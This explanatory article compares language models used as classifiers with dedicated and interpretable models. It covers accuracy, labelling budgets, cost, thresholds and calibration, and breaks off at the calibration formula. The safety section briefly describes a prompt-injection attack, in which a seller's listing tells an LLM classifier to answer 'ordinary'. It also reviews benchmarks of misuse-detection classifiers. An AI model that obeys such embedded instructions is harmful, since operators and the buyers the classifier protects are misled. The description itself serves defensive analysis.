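# Language models as classifiers compared with dedicated models: reliability, auditability and safety

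## Ways of building a classifier, and what is in dispute

A classifier is a software component that assigns an item to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that send support tickets to the right desk or decide whether a document contains personal data. For a long time, developers built classifiers by collecting examples, having people label them, and training a separate model for each task. Large language models (LLMs), which are general models trained on very large amounts of text, made a shorter method possible. A developer can give an LLM the labels, the policy and an item, and ask which label fits. The developer can also ask the LLM to write the classifier. Both practices have spread fast, and people who build and study such systems disagree about whether these practices make software more or less reliable, auditable and safe.

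Take an online marketplace that wants to catch sellers who ask for payment outside the site. It screens 10,000 listings, of which 200 make such a request. Its classifier flags 250 listings: 180 rightly, and 70 that are honest. Another 20 guilty listings go through. Three figures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that the classifier flagged rightly: 180 / 250 = 0.72.
- Recall is the share of true cases that it flagged: 180 / 200 = 0.90.
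- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.72 × 0.90 / (0.72 + 0.90) = 0.80.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A classifier that flagged all 10,000 listings would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.02, and its F1 would be about 0.04. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the true cases are rare. The marketplace's classifier classifies 9,910 listings correctly, or 99.1%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98%.

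Most classifiers compute a score and derive the label from it. The threshold is the score above which the system acts. If the marketplace lowers its threshold, it will usually catch some of the 20 listings it missed but also flag more honest sellers.

### What goes in, what happens, what comes out

The oldest design is the rule list, a series of if-then tests. The program runs the tests in order on the text of a listing, and the first match sets the label. For example, a rule might flag any listing that contains both "WhatsApp" and "deposit". Early content moderation relied on keyword filters of this sort. Small changes in spelling or wording were enough to evade them, according to *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025).

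Logistic regression uses a weighted sum instead of the tests. Its input is a set of features, such as whether the listing contains a phone number and how old the seller's account is. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). Training finds the weights that best fit the labelled examples.

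A fine-tuned encoder starts from a pretrained text model such as BERT, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers that summarise it. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) used the standard method of attaching a linear layer to these numbers, then training the whole model on labelled examples for up to four passes through the data. The linear layer is close to a logistic regression, except that nobody chose or named its features. It produces a probability for each label. Training fixes the set of labels, so a marketplace that also wants to catch counterfeit goods needs new examples and another training run.

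A prompted classifier receives the policy, the labels and the listing together as text. The LLM writes its verdict by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the surrounding program has to parse the result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains labelling as text completion. In its example, the most likely continuation of an instruction to classify a student's goal as specific or vague is one of those two words. The guide warns that the most likely continuation may not be the correct label. Developers can at least rule out answers outside the allowed labels with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that does not lead to an allowed label.

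A label-probability readout uses the same LLM and skips the writing. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, number the options in the prompt and begin the answer for the model, so that the only thing missing is a number. They then look up how probable the model makes each option's number, and divide by the total for all the options:

P(k) = p(k) / (p(1) + … + p(K))

Here p(k) is the probability that the model would write the number of option k, and K is the number of options. Suppose the model gives 0.57 to "asks for outside payment", 0.38 to "ordinary listing" and the remaining 0.05 to other text. The listing's score is 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, about six in ten listings with this score do ask for outside payment. On 231 benchmark questions, Li and Wagle's unmodified four-billion-parameter model was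 right 81.4% of the time both with this method and when it wrote its answers. The method's advantages are that it is faster and produces a score. However, Valdes Gonzalez points out that many providers of hosted LLMs do not expose these probabilities in a form that users can compare across models.

A decision model is a general model, offered as a product, that gives the same kind of output. It returns probabilities over options the caller names and writes no text. The company TypeSafe AI made the type popular with Jev, which it announced on 14 September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) dates the release to the 15th. TypeSafe calls this type of model a "System One model". The programmer Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, preferred "decision model", a name he credits to Maggie Appleton.

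The caller sends Jev a "state", such as a listing and the seller's record, and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three kinds of question: whether a statement is true, which of several options fits, and where the item falls on a scale. Jev handles each question separately and in parallel, and returns numbers. As with a prompted classifier, the caller can change the labels at every call, which BERT's fixed output layer does not allow. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of 4.2 cents per million input tokens, and writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true in the sense that Jev cannot return a label outside the caller's list, but it can still return the wrong label from that list.

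TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data, and describes the model as neither small nor an LLM. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first days after the release and traced most parts of the interface to older work, including the likelihood scoring that GPT-3 made familiar. They found no evidence so far that the new interface is itself more accurate than a comparable label-probability readout. Microsoft had released a competing model, Microsoft-Decision-1, by 13 October (Smith, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, 2026), and OpenAI opened its own version to all developers on 22 October (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026).

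A developer with labelled examples can also fine-tune an LLM on them, which changes its weights. The fine-tuned LLM has the same kind of input and output as a prompted classifier or a readout. Li and Wagle add a penalty for drifting from the original model, so that the LLM can still write ordinary text. Training helped their smallest model most. On a test with 77 kinds of banking query, its accuracy rose from 22.2% to 60.5%, while the larger model's rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. The training mixture included the training examples for this test.

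In an LLM-built component, the LLM does all or most of its work before the component is used. It may write a rule list, or label the examples from which a developer trains an encoder. The finished component then has the same kinds of inputs and outputs as any other rule list or encoder. *Against LLM maximalism*, an essay by Explosion, the company behind the language-processing library spaCy, recommends this approach: "Let LLMs train their own cheaper and more reliable replacements." Some components still use an LLM when they run. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), an LLM proposes features in plain language and refines them over several rounds, and a readable classifier combines them, but an LLM still has to judge whether each feature is present in every new item.

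### Small, dedicated, interpretable

People who argue about these designs often use "small", "dedicated" and "interpretable" interchangeably. "Small" refers only to size. A dedicated model is trained for one classification task on labelled examples of that task. A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its full calculation.

| Design | Small | Dedicated | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
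| Rule list | Yes | Written for one task, usually without training | Yes, while it is short |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | Yes, with few and meaningful features |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Compared with an LLM | Yes | No |
| Prompted classifier | Usually not | No | No |
| Label-probability readout | Usually not | No | No |
| Decision model | Varies; undisclosed for Jev | No | No |
| Fine-tuned LLM | Usually not | Yes, if trained for one task | No |
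| LLM-built component | Depends on what the LLM built | Depends | Depends |

The fine-tuned encoder causes most of the confusion, because many engineers have it in mind when they recommend a small dedicated model, yet nobody can read how it reaches a decision. Explosion acknowledges that the small transformer it recommends is "just the same model architecture as an LLM", cut to a convenient size and set up for one task. Even a simpler design can be small and still hard to read. A logistic regression with a weight for each of 50,000 words runs on a cheap laptop, but no auditor can follow its sum by eye.

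### Reliability, auditability, correctability and safety

A reliable classifier is accurate and gives the same answer when it sees the same case again. Consistency needs its own test because overall scores can hide disagreements on individual cases. Two versions of the marketplace's classifier could have identical precision, recall and F1, each missing 20 guilty listings and flagging 70 honest ones. If none of these errors overlapped, the versions would disagree about 180 listings. Research reviewed in *Beyond accuracy* (2026) shows that LLM outputs vary with the prompt, the run and the configuration even where overall performance is similar. The review also cites earlier work by Marx and colleagues, which found that dedicated models with similar performance can contradict each other on individual cases too.

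Auditability means that an outsider can establish what the system decided and why. If one of the 70 honest sellers complains, someone has to find the listing as it stood when it was classified, the version of the classifier that ran and the score it gave, and then trace the score to something in the listing. Finding these requires records, and tracing the score requires a calculation that people can understand. A short rule list is therefore not fully auditable without logs, and an LLM may not be even with perfect logs.

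A system is correctable if its owner can repair an error and check that the repair has not made other verdicts wrong. Safety concerns what happens when the classifier is wrong or someone attacks it. Buyers can lose money to the 20 missed listings, and sellers can lose income from the 70 false alarms if the site deletes listings without human review. A dishonest seller can also include a line in the listing that instructs the LLM to answer "ordinary". Writing "Wh4tsApp" can get past a keyword rule, so a rule list that is easy to audit may still be very easy to evade.

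### The two cases, and a reply

The case for small interpretable classifiers starts with being able to examine and change each part of a system separately. Explosion's essay, from the early years of commercial LLMs, advises developers to split a task into steps, test each step against labelled examples and fix the one that fails. This is difficult with a single large prompt. In the essay's example, a team uses an LLM to summarise what people write about a company, and is later asked to show the underlying posts. The team writes a second prompt to find them, but it selects a somewhat different set of posts, so the summaries no longer match the evidence. If the marketplace had used a rule for phone numbers and a separate logistic regression for payment language, a developer could see which of them had flagged an honest seller and change only that one.

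Valdes Gonzalez also argues that the owner of a trained encoder controls its files (weights, settings, training logs) and can version, rerun and roll them back, whereas the provider of a hosted LLM can change the model behind the same address. The complaint about reasons applies even more to decision models, since an LLM will at least offer a justification, though not necessarily a true one. Willison calls Jev a further step towards the black box because a number doesn't show which words in a message made it look like spam.

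These arguments do not all support the same models. Only an interpretable classifier lets a developer find a fault by reading the model's calculation. Developers can isolate and test an encoder, which is useful, but its internal workings are as opaque as an LLM's. The custody argument supports any model whose files the owner holds, including an open-weight LLM on the owner's machines. One of Explosion's main objections, that LLMs take seconds to answer, is much weaker for models that answer in a fraction of a second.

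The other case is a warning about improvised classifiers. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026), an account from production use, reports that LLMs substantially reduce the time and knowledge needed to build a classifier, but building a test set offsets part of that saving. This gives a hurried developer a reason to skip the test. A coding assistant can add a payment filter, a counterfeit filter and an urgency sorter to the marketplace in an afternoon, before anyone has labelled any listings to test them on.

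*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* shows how such failures can go unnoticed. In its experiments, an LLM without training examples scored 50.7% on a credit-risk task with two outcomes. The model leaned heavily towards one answer regardless of the applicant, but only a count for each class revealed this. The score alone could be mistaken for a sign that the task was hard. The paper also warns that a bad feature extractor can corrupt transparent logic. For example, the rule "Flag the listing if the seller wants to continue the conversation elsewhere" is easy to read, but it gives unreliable results if the LLM that checks for such requests cannot recognise them.

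The two cases overlap less than they seem to. Someone who wants readable parts may accept a rule list written by an LLM because it can be checked line by line, but someone who worries about unwatched parts will ask who will check it. Classifiers built by hand can also go unwatched, so the second worry is mostly about how easy to build and how numerous such parts have become.

People who use LLMs as classifiers reply that a written policy is itself readable and quick to change. Palla and colleagues describe the traditional arrangement, in which policy specialists write guidelines, annotators apply them to thousands of items, and a model learns from the labels. When the policy changes, relabelling the old data is often impractical. A prompt contains the policy in plain words, so if the marketplace decides to permit bank transfers for used cars, an employee can add a sentence without assembling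 a new training set. *Case as Judge* (2026) also describes this advantage. Subject experts can help adjust the prompt too. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* reports that adjusting it in plain English helped researchers understand and trust the system.

Critics reply that a model may not follow an instruction correctly even when people can read it easily. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, differently styled versions of one moderation policy and had it sort requests for music playlists. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise one reached accuracies of 0.7890 and 0.7897, yet led to different verdicts on some requests. They add that when a verdict is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the wording or the model's interpretation of it is at fault. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not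 enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, stress that an operator's policy is one of several layers of instructions, and that the model developer's instructions take precedence. They grant that editing a sentence is easy, but say the pace of change depends on the evaluation and trials a new prompt needs before anyone relies on it.

Defenders of putting the written policy in a prompt can point out that training a model on labelled examples also loses some of the policy's meaning. Annotators misunderstand guidelines and disagree with one another, as Palla and colleagues at Spotify acknowledge, and the trained model absorbs their disagreements without leaving a record of them. For prompts, the researchers propose testing several phrasings before deployment and recording every change and the reason for it. They concede that documenting changes as small as a comma is a burden, but that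 omitting them makes it hard to follow how enforcement has shifted.

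## Accuracy, and how many labelled examples a dedicated model needs

Whether a dedicated model is more accurate than an LLM given a written policy depends mostly on how many labelled examples there are to train it. An LLM can apply general knowledge to a task it has never seen. It can recognise "text me and I'll send you my bank details" as a request for payment outside the marketplace without any examples from that marketplace, because its training text contained many similar sentences. A dedicated model learns the task's specific boundary from labelled examples, including moderators' habits that nobody wrote into the policy, such as always letting furniture sellers take cash on collection.

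Thumbtack, an online marketplace for home services, has categories of this local kind. In *Beyond the Hype*, Kokkodis, Demsyn-Jones and Raghavan (2025) sorted its customers' descriptions and photos of jobs into 95 categories, such as "handyman". The correct category was that of the professional the customer had chosen. They used a pretrained model to turn each request into numbers and trained a logistic regression on 37,634 past requests. On 7,488 later requests, its accuracy was 49.5% higher than that of GPT-4o mini with the best of more than ten prompts. The regression could learn which jobs Thumbtack's customers take to a handyman from thousands of past choices, information that general text about home repairs doesn't contain. Much stronger LLMs have appeared since, so the size of the gap is out of date, but they would still lack this information unless the prompt supplied it.

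### Airbnb's production benchmark

*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha) reports a test on live business at Airbnb with models from autumn 2026. The classifier screens users' content for violations of Airbnb's pricing and payment rules, much like the marketplace's filter. It runs thousands of times a minute and decides whether content goes online, so it must return a score within 200 milliseconds. False alarms are harmful because they block honest users. The test set held 10,000 examples, weighted so that some counted more than others in the results.

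Without further training, Gemma4-E2B, an open-weight LLM with two billion effective parameters, had an F1 of 0.563. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's own examples raised this to 0.902, with a median response time of 35 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic host, took about 900 milliseconds. With a 400-word prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of 0.88. A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples added one to three points to the hosted LLMs' scores and brought them roughly level with the fine-tuned model. The longer prompt helped the untuned models within the 100-millisecond limit only modestly, and they stayed far behind. Jev was the most accurate of these.

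At Airbnb's volume, the fine-tuned model costs about 1% as much to run as the frontier models. The saving depends on traffic, because a rented graphics processor costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while hosted models are billed by the token. Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were cheaper. If the marketplace received its 10,000 listings over a day, or about seven a minute, a hosted model would cost less.

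The accuracy result is best read as a tie. Gibson and Elmalaha reported F1 at the best possible threshold for models that return scores, but most hosted LLMs returned only a single verdict. This slightly favours the fine-tuned model, although they report that other measures ranked the models almost identically. OpenAI has also released GPT-6.2 Sol since the comparison. The fine-tuned model's advantage in speed and running cost is far too large for either point to matter.

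The winning model in Airbnb's comparison is an LLM. Fine-tuning made it a dedicated model but did not make it interpretable, so the result supports training a model for the task but is not evidence for interpretable classifiers.

### How many examples it takes

Most developers don't have hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2025) compared eight language models on eight classification tasks, training the specialised models on growing numbers of examples. On average, the specialised models needed about 100 labelled examples to match general models used without further training.

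Small training sets give unstable results, since a lucky choice of examples can make a model look good. When Pecher and colleagues accounted for this variation, the number of labelled examples a dedicated model needed to match a general one rose by 100% to 200%, to between 200 and 300. Tasks with only two categories also needed far more, in some cases thousands. The study first appeared in February 2024, so the general models it tested are several generations old, and better ones should raise the number of examples needed.

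Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, repeated the exercise against a current product, Jev. Their main dedicated model was DeBERTa-v3-large, a fine-tuned encoder. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open LLM with four billion parameters, by training a small set of added weights. They measured macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category. They counted a trained model as overtaking Jev only when the whole 95% interval for the difference lay above zero.

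| Dataset and number of categories | Jev, no examples | DeBERTa, all examples | Examples DeBERTa needed to overtake Jev | Examples the fine-tuned LLM needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, hate speech (3) | 0.514 | 0.703 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB, financial sentiment (3) | 0.752 | 0.870 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6, types of question (6) | 0.922 | 0.971 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
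| HWU64, requests to a home assistant (64) | 0.908 | 0.939 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150, requests to an assistant (150) | 0.978 | 0.980 | Not clearly reached with 14,939 | 500–2,500, marginally |

The number of categories is part of the explanation. A budget of 2,500 examples gives each HateXplain category 833 on average, but each CLINC150 category only 17. With 100 examples, 50 of the 150 CLINC150 categories have none, and DeBERTa scored 76.3 points below Jev. Iqbal and colleagues point out that Jev's own score also matters, because it left a trained model a lot of room to improve on hate speech but almost none on CLINC150.

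Jev's starting score may also reconcile the two studies. Pecher and colleagues found that tasks with two categories needed the most examples, while Iqbal and colleagues, who tested no two-category tasks, found that the number needed rose with the number of categories. Both results make sense if a dedicated model needs many examples wherever a general model already does well without any. Two-category questions, such as whether a review is favourable, often follow ordinary usage closely, so an LLM can do well on them without examples.

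The fine-tuned LLM needed fewer examples than the encoder because it could already use the names and descriptions of the options. At 100 examples on CLINC150, it was only 2.6 points behind Jev. It eventually took a tiny lead there, but the lead disappeared when the researchers had to set aside some of the examples to choose the best version of the model.

The simplest trained model in the study was a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs. It overtook Jev on hate speech with 500 to 1,000 examples. On the other tasks it never overtook Jev, but with all the examples it was only 0.8 to 5.9 points behind. Some owners may accept that gap in exchange for a calculation they can inspect, provided they limit the model to few enough words to read through.

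For HWU64 and CLINC150, these counts come from tests in which each model chose among 18 to 22 options known to include the right answer. A real system would first have to narrow the options to that group, and every model lost five to six points of accuracy when Iqbal and colleagues added an automatic step to do this. They tested no frontier LLMs.

A very small training set can be enough when the vocabulary is specialised. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) used 378 public submissions about where Germany should store nuclear waste. They trained simple classifiers on 189 of them, spread over 14 topics, and tested on the rest, repeating this with ten different splits. LLMs given no examples were no more accurate than the best simple classifier and used far more energy. The LLMs were open models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen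 2.5, which newer models now outperform.

### Reviews, Reddit comments and departing customers

Valdes Gonzalez compared encoders of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of training examples. The best results by macro-F1, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Training examples | Best encoder | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
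| IMDB, film reviews, 2 categories | 25,000 | 94.84 | 96.48 |
| SST-2, phrases from reviews, 2 categories | 47,144 | 94.42 | 94.41 |
| AG News, news topics, 4 categories | 120,000 | 94.63 | 91.35 |
| DBPedia, kinds of thing described, 14 categories | 560,000 | 99.40 | 98.83 |

The encoders still trailed the LLMs on film reviews after training on 25,000 examples. They clearly beat the LLMs on news topics, perhaps because the dataset has its own convention for separating, say, business news from technology news, and an encoder can learn it. Valdes Gonzalez tested LLMs that their makers have since replaced, and a newer LLM might close a three-point gap.

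*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger lead for dedicated models, using 900 Reddit comments on three false or misleading claims. Two annotators labelled each comment as "belief" (spreads the claim), "fact-check" (corrects it) or "other". RoBERTa, an encoder, reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 after training on 240 comments per claim. The best LLM without examples was Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42, and the other LLMs tested were Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 and three Llama models. Newer versions of both Claude models exist.

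Much of this gap may arise because the LLMs' prompt did not explain how the annotators applied the labels. It used the phrase "spreads misinformation", from which few people would guess what the annotators' guidance covered. For a claim about a billionaire couple owning California's water, the guidance counted public outrage and anger at billionaires as belief, and for a claim about Donald Trump and bleach it included ridicule and political humour. When Lee and colleagues gave the LLMs more specific labels, such as "outrage", Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose to between 0.52 and 0.65, depending on the claim. RoBERTa still scored higher on all three claims, but only by 0.56 to 0.54 on the claim about a deported man's tattoos.

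By contrast, trained classifiers did poorly at detecting customer churn. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) tested 16 decision models, seven prompted LLMs and two trained classifiers on whether a message shows that a customer intends to leave a given company. The test, run in November 2026, used 317 pairs of message and company. GPT-6.2 Sol had an F1 of 0.94 and the six best decision models scored 0.93 to 0.95, while the trained classifiers scored 0.62 and 0.65. For some messages, the correct label depends on the company. For example, "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" signals a loss for Swisscom and a gain for Salt. On these messages, the trained classifiers were right 51% and 60% of the time, close to guessing.

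This comparison puts dedicated models at a disadvantage. Both trained classifiers were logistic regressions with default settings, one using word counts and the other a numerical summary of each sentence. Each learned a two-way task from only about 250 examples. Weisser and Lukassen did not fine-tune an encoder. The messages came from paid volunteers in a game-like setting. The corpus has been public since 2018, so the general models may have seen it in training. But a company with a few hundred labelled messages and no machine-learning team might well build something similar, and for that company the general model is the better choice. The choice of model still matters, because the weakest decision model scored only 0.73.

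### General LLMs against purpose-built safety classifiers

In one benchmark, general LLMs detected misuse of chatbots more accurately than products sold for that purpose. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, asked six general LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether users' requests were harmful. On a combined score for detection and false alarms, all six scored higher (0.825 to 0.926) than the five specialised products in the main comparison (0.646 to 0.820).

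LLM Guard caught no plainly worded harmful requests in nine of 11 categories of harm. Averaged over the categories, Llama Guard 4, a Meta model made for content moderation, caught about 63% of these requests and GPT-4 caught about 85%. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that several products had learned the form of known attacks but could not recognise harmful content itself.

Some of the products were not designed for everything the test covered. Prompt Guard, for instance, detects manipulated prompts, so its failure to flag an ordinary question about weapons is weak evidence of how well it does that. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it helped sort the test requests before people reviewed them. Neither point explains Llama Guard 4's result, because it was built for moderation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no part in the sorting, also did far better than it.

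*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark from the same organisation, found that the gap had closed. It tested 33 systems and ran each specialised one only on its main use. The specialised Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests, with no false alarms on 300 harmless ones. The open LLM gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% with 0.3% false alarms, and the difference in detection was not statistically significant. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 95.8% of harmful answers and GPT-5.2 caught 95.4%. Results on disguised requests were mixed.

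The two benchmarks used different data and mostly different products, so they cannot show how much any single product improved. BELLS-O also left out borderline cases, which makes it easier than real moderation. There are LLMs newer than GPT-5.2, but scores on this test are already so high that they have little room to do better. The results suggest that a good specialised classifier can match a general LLM on clear-cut content, but that labelling a product "specialised" is not evidence that it will.

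### Speed and running cost

When models are equally accurate, the choice between them often depends on speed and cost. Costs in this table are per million items unless stated otherwise. The studies used different texts and hardware, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Study | Dedicated model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson and Elmalaha | Fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B: 35 ms, one rented processor | GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5: about 900 ms, about 100 times the cost at Airbnb's volume |
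| Valdes Gonzalez | Encoders: 98–622 ms, $5–33 | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5: 326–1,435 ms, $192–2,702 |
| Weisser and Lukassen | Logistic regression: 1–9 ms, no charge per item | GPT-6.2 Sol: 1,500 ms, $684; Jev: 260 ms, $19 |
| Waibl and colleagues | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B: 130 ms, $86, or $11 in batches | GPT-5.2: 1,120 ms, $950 |

Dedicated models are usually faster, but this depends on the hardware. When Valdes Gonzalez ran the encoders on two ordinary processor cores, GPT-4o classified long film reviews faster than BERT or RoBERTa. Decision models have narrowed the difference in cost most. Jev cost $19, which is within the range for encoders, although the churn messages averaged only eight words. On Airbnb's task, which had a longer prompt and heavy traffic, Jev cost nearly five times as much as the company's own processor.

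None of these figures includes the work of labelling. A person who labels two listings a minute needs about 42 hours to label 5,000, and may have to start again when the policy changes. For tasks with little traffic or rules that change weekly, Gibson and Elmalaha themselves recommend a hosted frontier model with a good prompt.

### Rare classes

Average scores can hide complete failure on a small group of cases. The marketplace's classifier catches 180 of the 200 listings that break the rules. Suppose ten of those 200 ask for payment in gift cards. The classifier could miss all ten and still have a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.80.

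Real results show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6's macro-F1 of 0.42 on the Reddit comments was the average of 0.54 for fact-checks, 0.55 for other comments and only 0.17 for belief, the category that matters most to someone tracking misinformation. RoBERTa scored 0.52 on belief. In the 2025 misuse benchmark, GPT-4 caught every request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but only 30% of those in the category "expert advice". Llama Guard 4 caught 47% of the expert advice requests, more than any of the six LLMs, although it was far behind them on average.

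Test sets can also make rare cases look easier to detect by including a larger share of them than occurs in practice. One small general LLM in BELLS-O, ministral-3b-2512, caught 96.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 6.9% of harmless ones. The test contained 1,000 harmful answers and 300 harmless ones, so about 98% of the answers it flagged were harmful. If the same rates held at the marketplace, where 200 listings in 10,000 should be flagged, it would catch 192 of them but also flag 676 listings from honest sellers, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

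Rarity also increases the number of listings people must read to collect enough examples. A random sample of 100 listings would contain about two that break the rules. If ten in every 10,000 listings request gift cards, finding 100 such requests would mean reading about 100,000 listings. Developers can search for likely cases first, as Lee and colleagues did when they used GPT-4o to pick candidates from 65,173 comments for people to check. This risks filling the dataset with cases that an LLM recognises easily, though Lee and colleagues checked for this and found little sign of it.

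Kokkodis and colleagues expect general knowledge to help most with rare categories, but their own comparison covered only 95 frequent ones out of several hundred. An LLM can start looking for gift cards given just a sentence about them, but checking that it finds them still takes labelled cases. If it catches eight out of ten labelled cases, the 95% interval for its true recall runs from about 44% to 97%.

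## From score to decision: probabilities and thresholds

Suppose the marketplace decides that 70 false alarms in 10,000 listings are too many. If its classifier returns scores, an employee can raise the threshold and recount the errors on labelled listings to see how many more violations get through. If the classifier is an LLM that answers only "yes" or "no", there is no threshold to raise, so the employee has to reword the prompt, perhaps by adding "flag only clear cases". The employee cannot predict how much the new wording will change the number of either kind of error, or which other verdicts it will change.

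Scores also let an operator choose one error rate in advance. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) aimed for 1% false alarms from detectors of AI-written text. It set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 30,925 human-written abstracts that no detector had seen in training. The marketplace could do the same by setting its threshold so that only 98 of its 9,800 honest listings score above it. For a commercial detector, the study used the vendor's verdict at the default setting, so the vendor had in effect chosen the false alarm rate.

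Changing a threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, and for some classifiers the reduction is small compared with the increase. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) uses encoders to predict when a facilitator would step into an online discussion, and describes the adjustable threshold as an advantage over LLMs. In its test, however, raising the threshold lost many true cases and hardly improved precision.

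### Getting a score from an LLM

A developer can estimate an LLM's confidence by reading its probability for each label, asking it to state its confidence, or running the same item several times and counting how often each answer appears. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared these methods on four datasets with the open model Qwen3-32B. The researchers withheld the least confident answers first and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers over every possible share withheld. Random confidence scores gave an average accuracy of 0.652.

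| Method | What the number is | Share of scores on the five commonest values | Average accuracy | Cost relative to a bare label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | How probable the model makes the label as the next piece of text | 0% | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Written confidence | A number the model writes about its own answer | 92% | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Repeated sampling, four runs | The share of runs that gave the same label | 100% | 0.683 | 4.0 |
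| Written confidence, weighted | The average of the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities | 1% | 0.736 | 1.7 |

When a model writes its confidence as a number, an operator has few thresholds to choose from. On a set of film-review phrases, Qwen3-32B wrote only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a stated confidence of exactly 95%. A threshold that withheld 23.6% of the answers raised accuracy on the rest to 97.9%. Reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which withheld 39.7%. Weighting the digits by their probabilities gave hundreds of distinct values, which made it possible to reach 98% by withholding only 28.1%. This method does not work when a provider hides the model's probabilities.

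Repeated sampling measures how consistently the model gives an answer, so a mistake repeated in all four runs gets a perfect score. Counting votes works better when the voters differ, as in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tested LLMs that judge whether a phone-operating agent has completed its task. The judges called 95% to 100% of their own verdicts "high" confidence and none "low", which made the written confidence useless as a score. The paper then counted how many of six judging methods voted for success, which gives the operator an adjustable threshold but requires running all six methods. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, requiring three votes gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%, while requiring five gave 95.1% and 67.4%.

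A label probability takes little compute to obtain and is finely graded, but it measures how likely the label is to follow the prompt as text, so it depends on everything in the prompt before the label. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to factual questions and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The order of the answers also changed, so no simple rescaling could convert one set of scores into the other. The effect may be smaller when the model chooses from a short list of labels, because free answers allow many wordings. Still, a marketplace that edits its prompt should expect to set its threshold again.

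*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating a model's label probabilities and its written confidence as interchangeable. Either can be trustworthy when the other, from the same model, is not.

Users of hosted LLMs often cannot get the label probability. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message stating that the company's reasoning models do not support log probabilities. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had. A developer who had set a threshold on Gemini 2.5 Flash's probabilities would have been unable to apply it after upgrading to either model. Both companies have released newer models since these reports.

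Decision models return a probability as their main output, so the caller does not have to extract one. However, Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and Tang and Zheng point out that this limits its use for labels rarer than 1%. If one listing in a thousand asks for gift cards, the operator may need to distinguish a score of 0.001 from one of 0.004, but Jev returns both as 0.00.

### Calibration

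A classifier is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and the usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the N test items into bins by confidence, usually the probability of the chosen label, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

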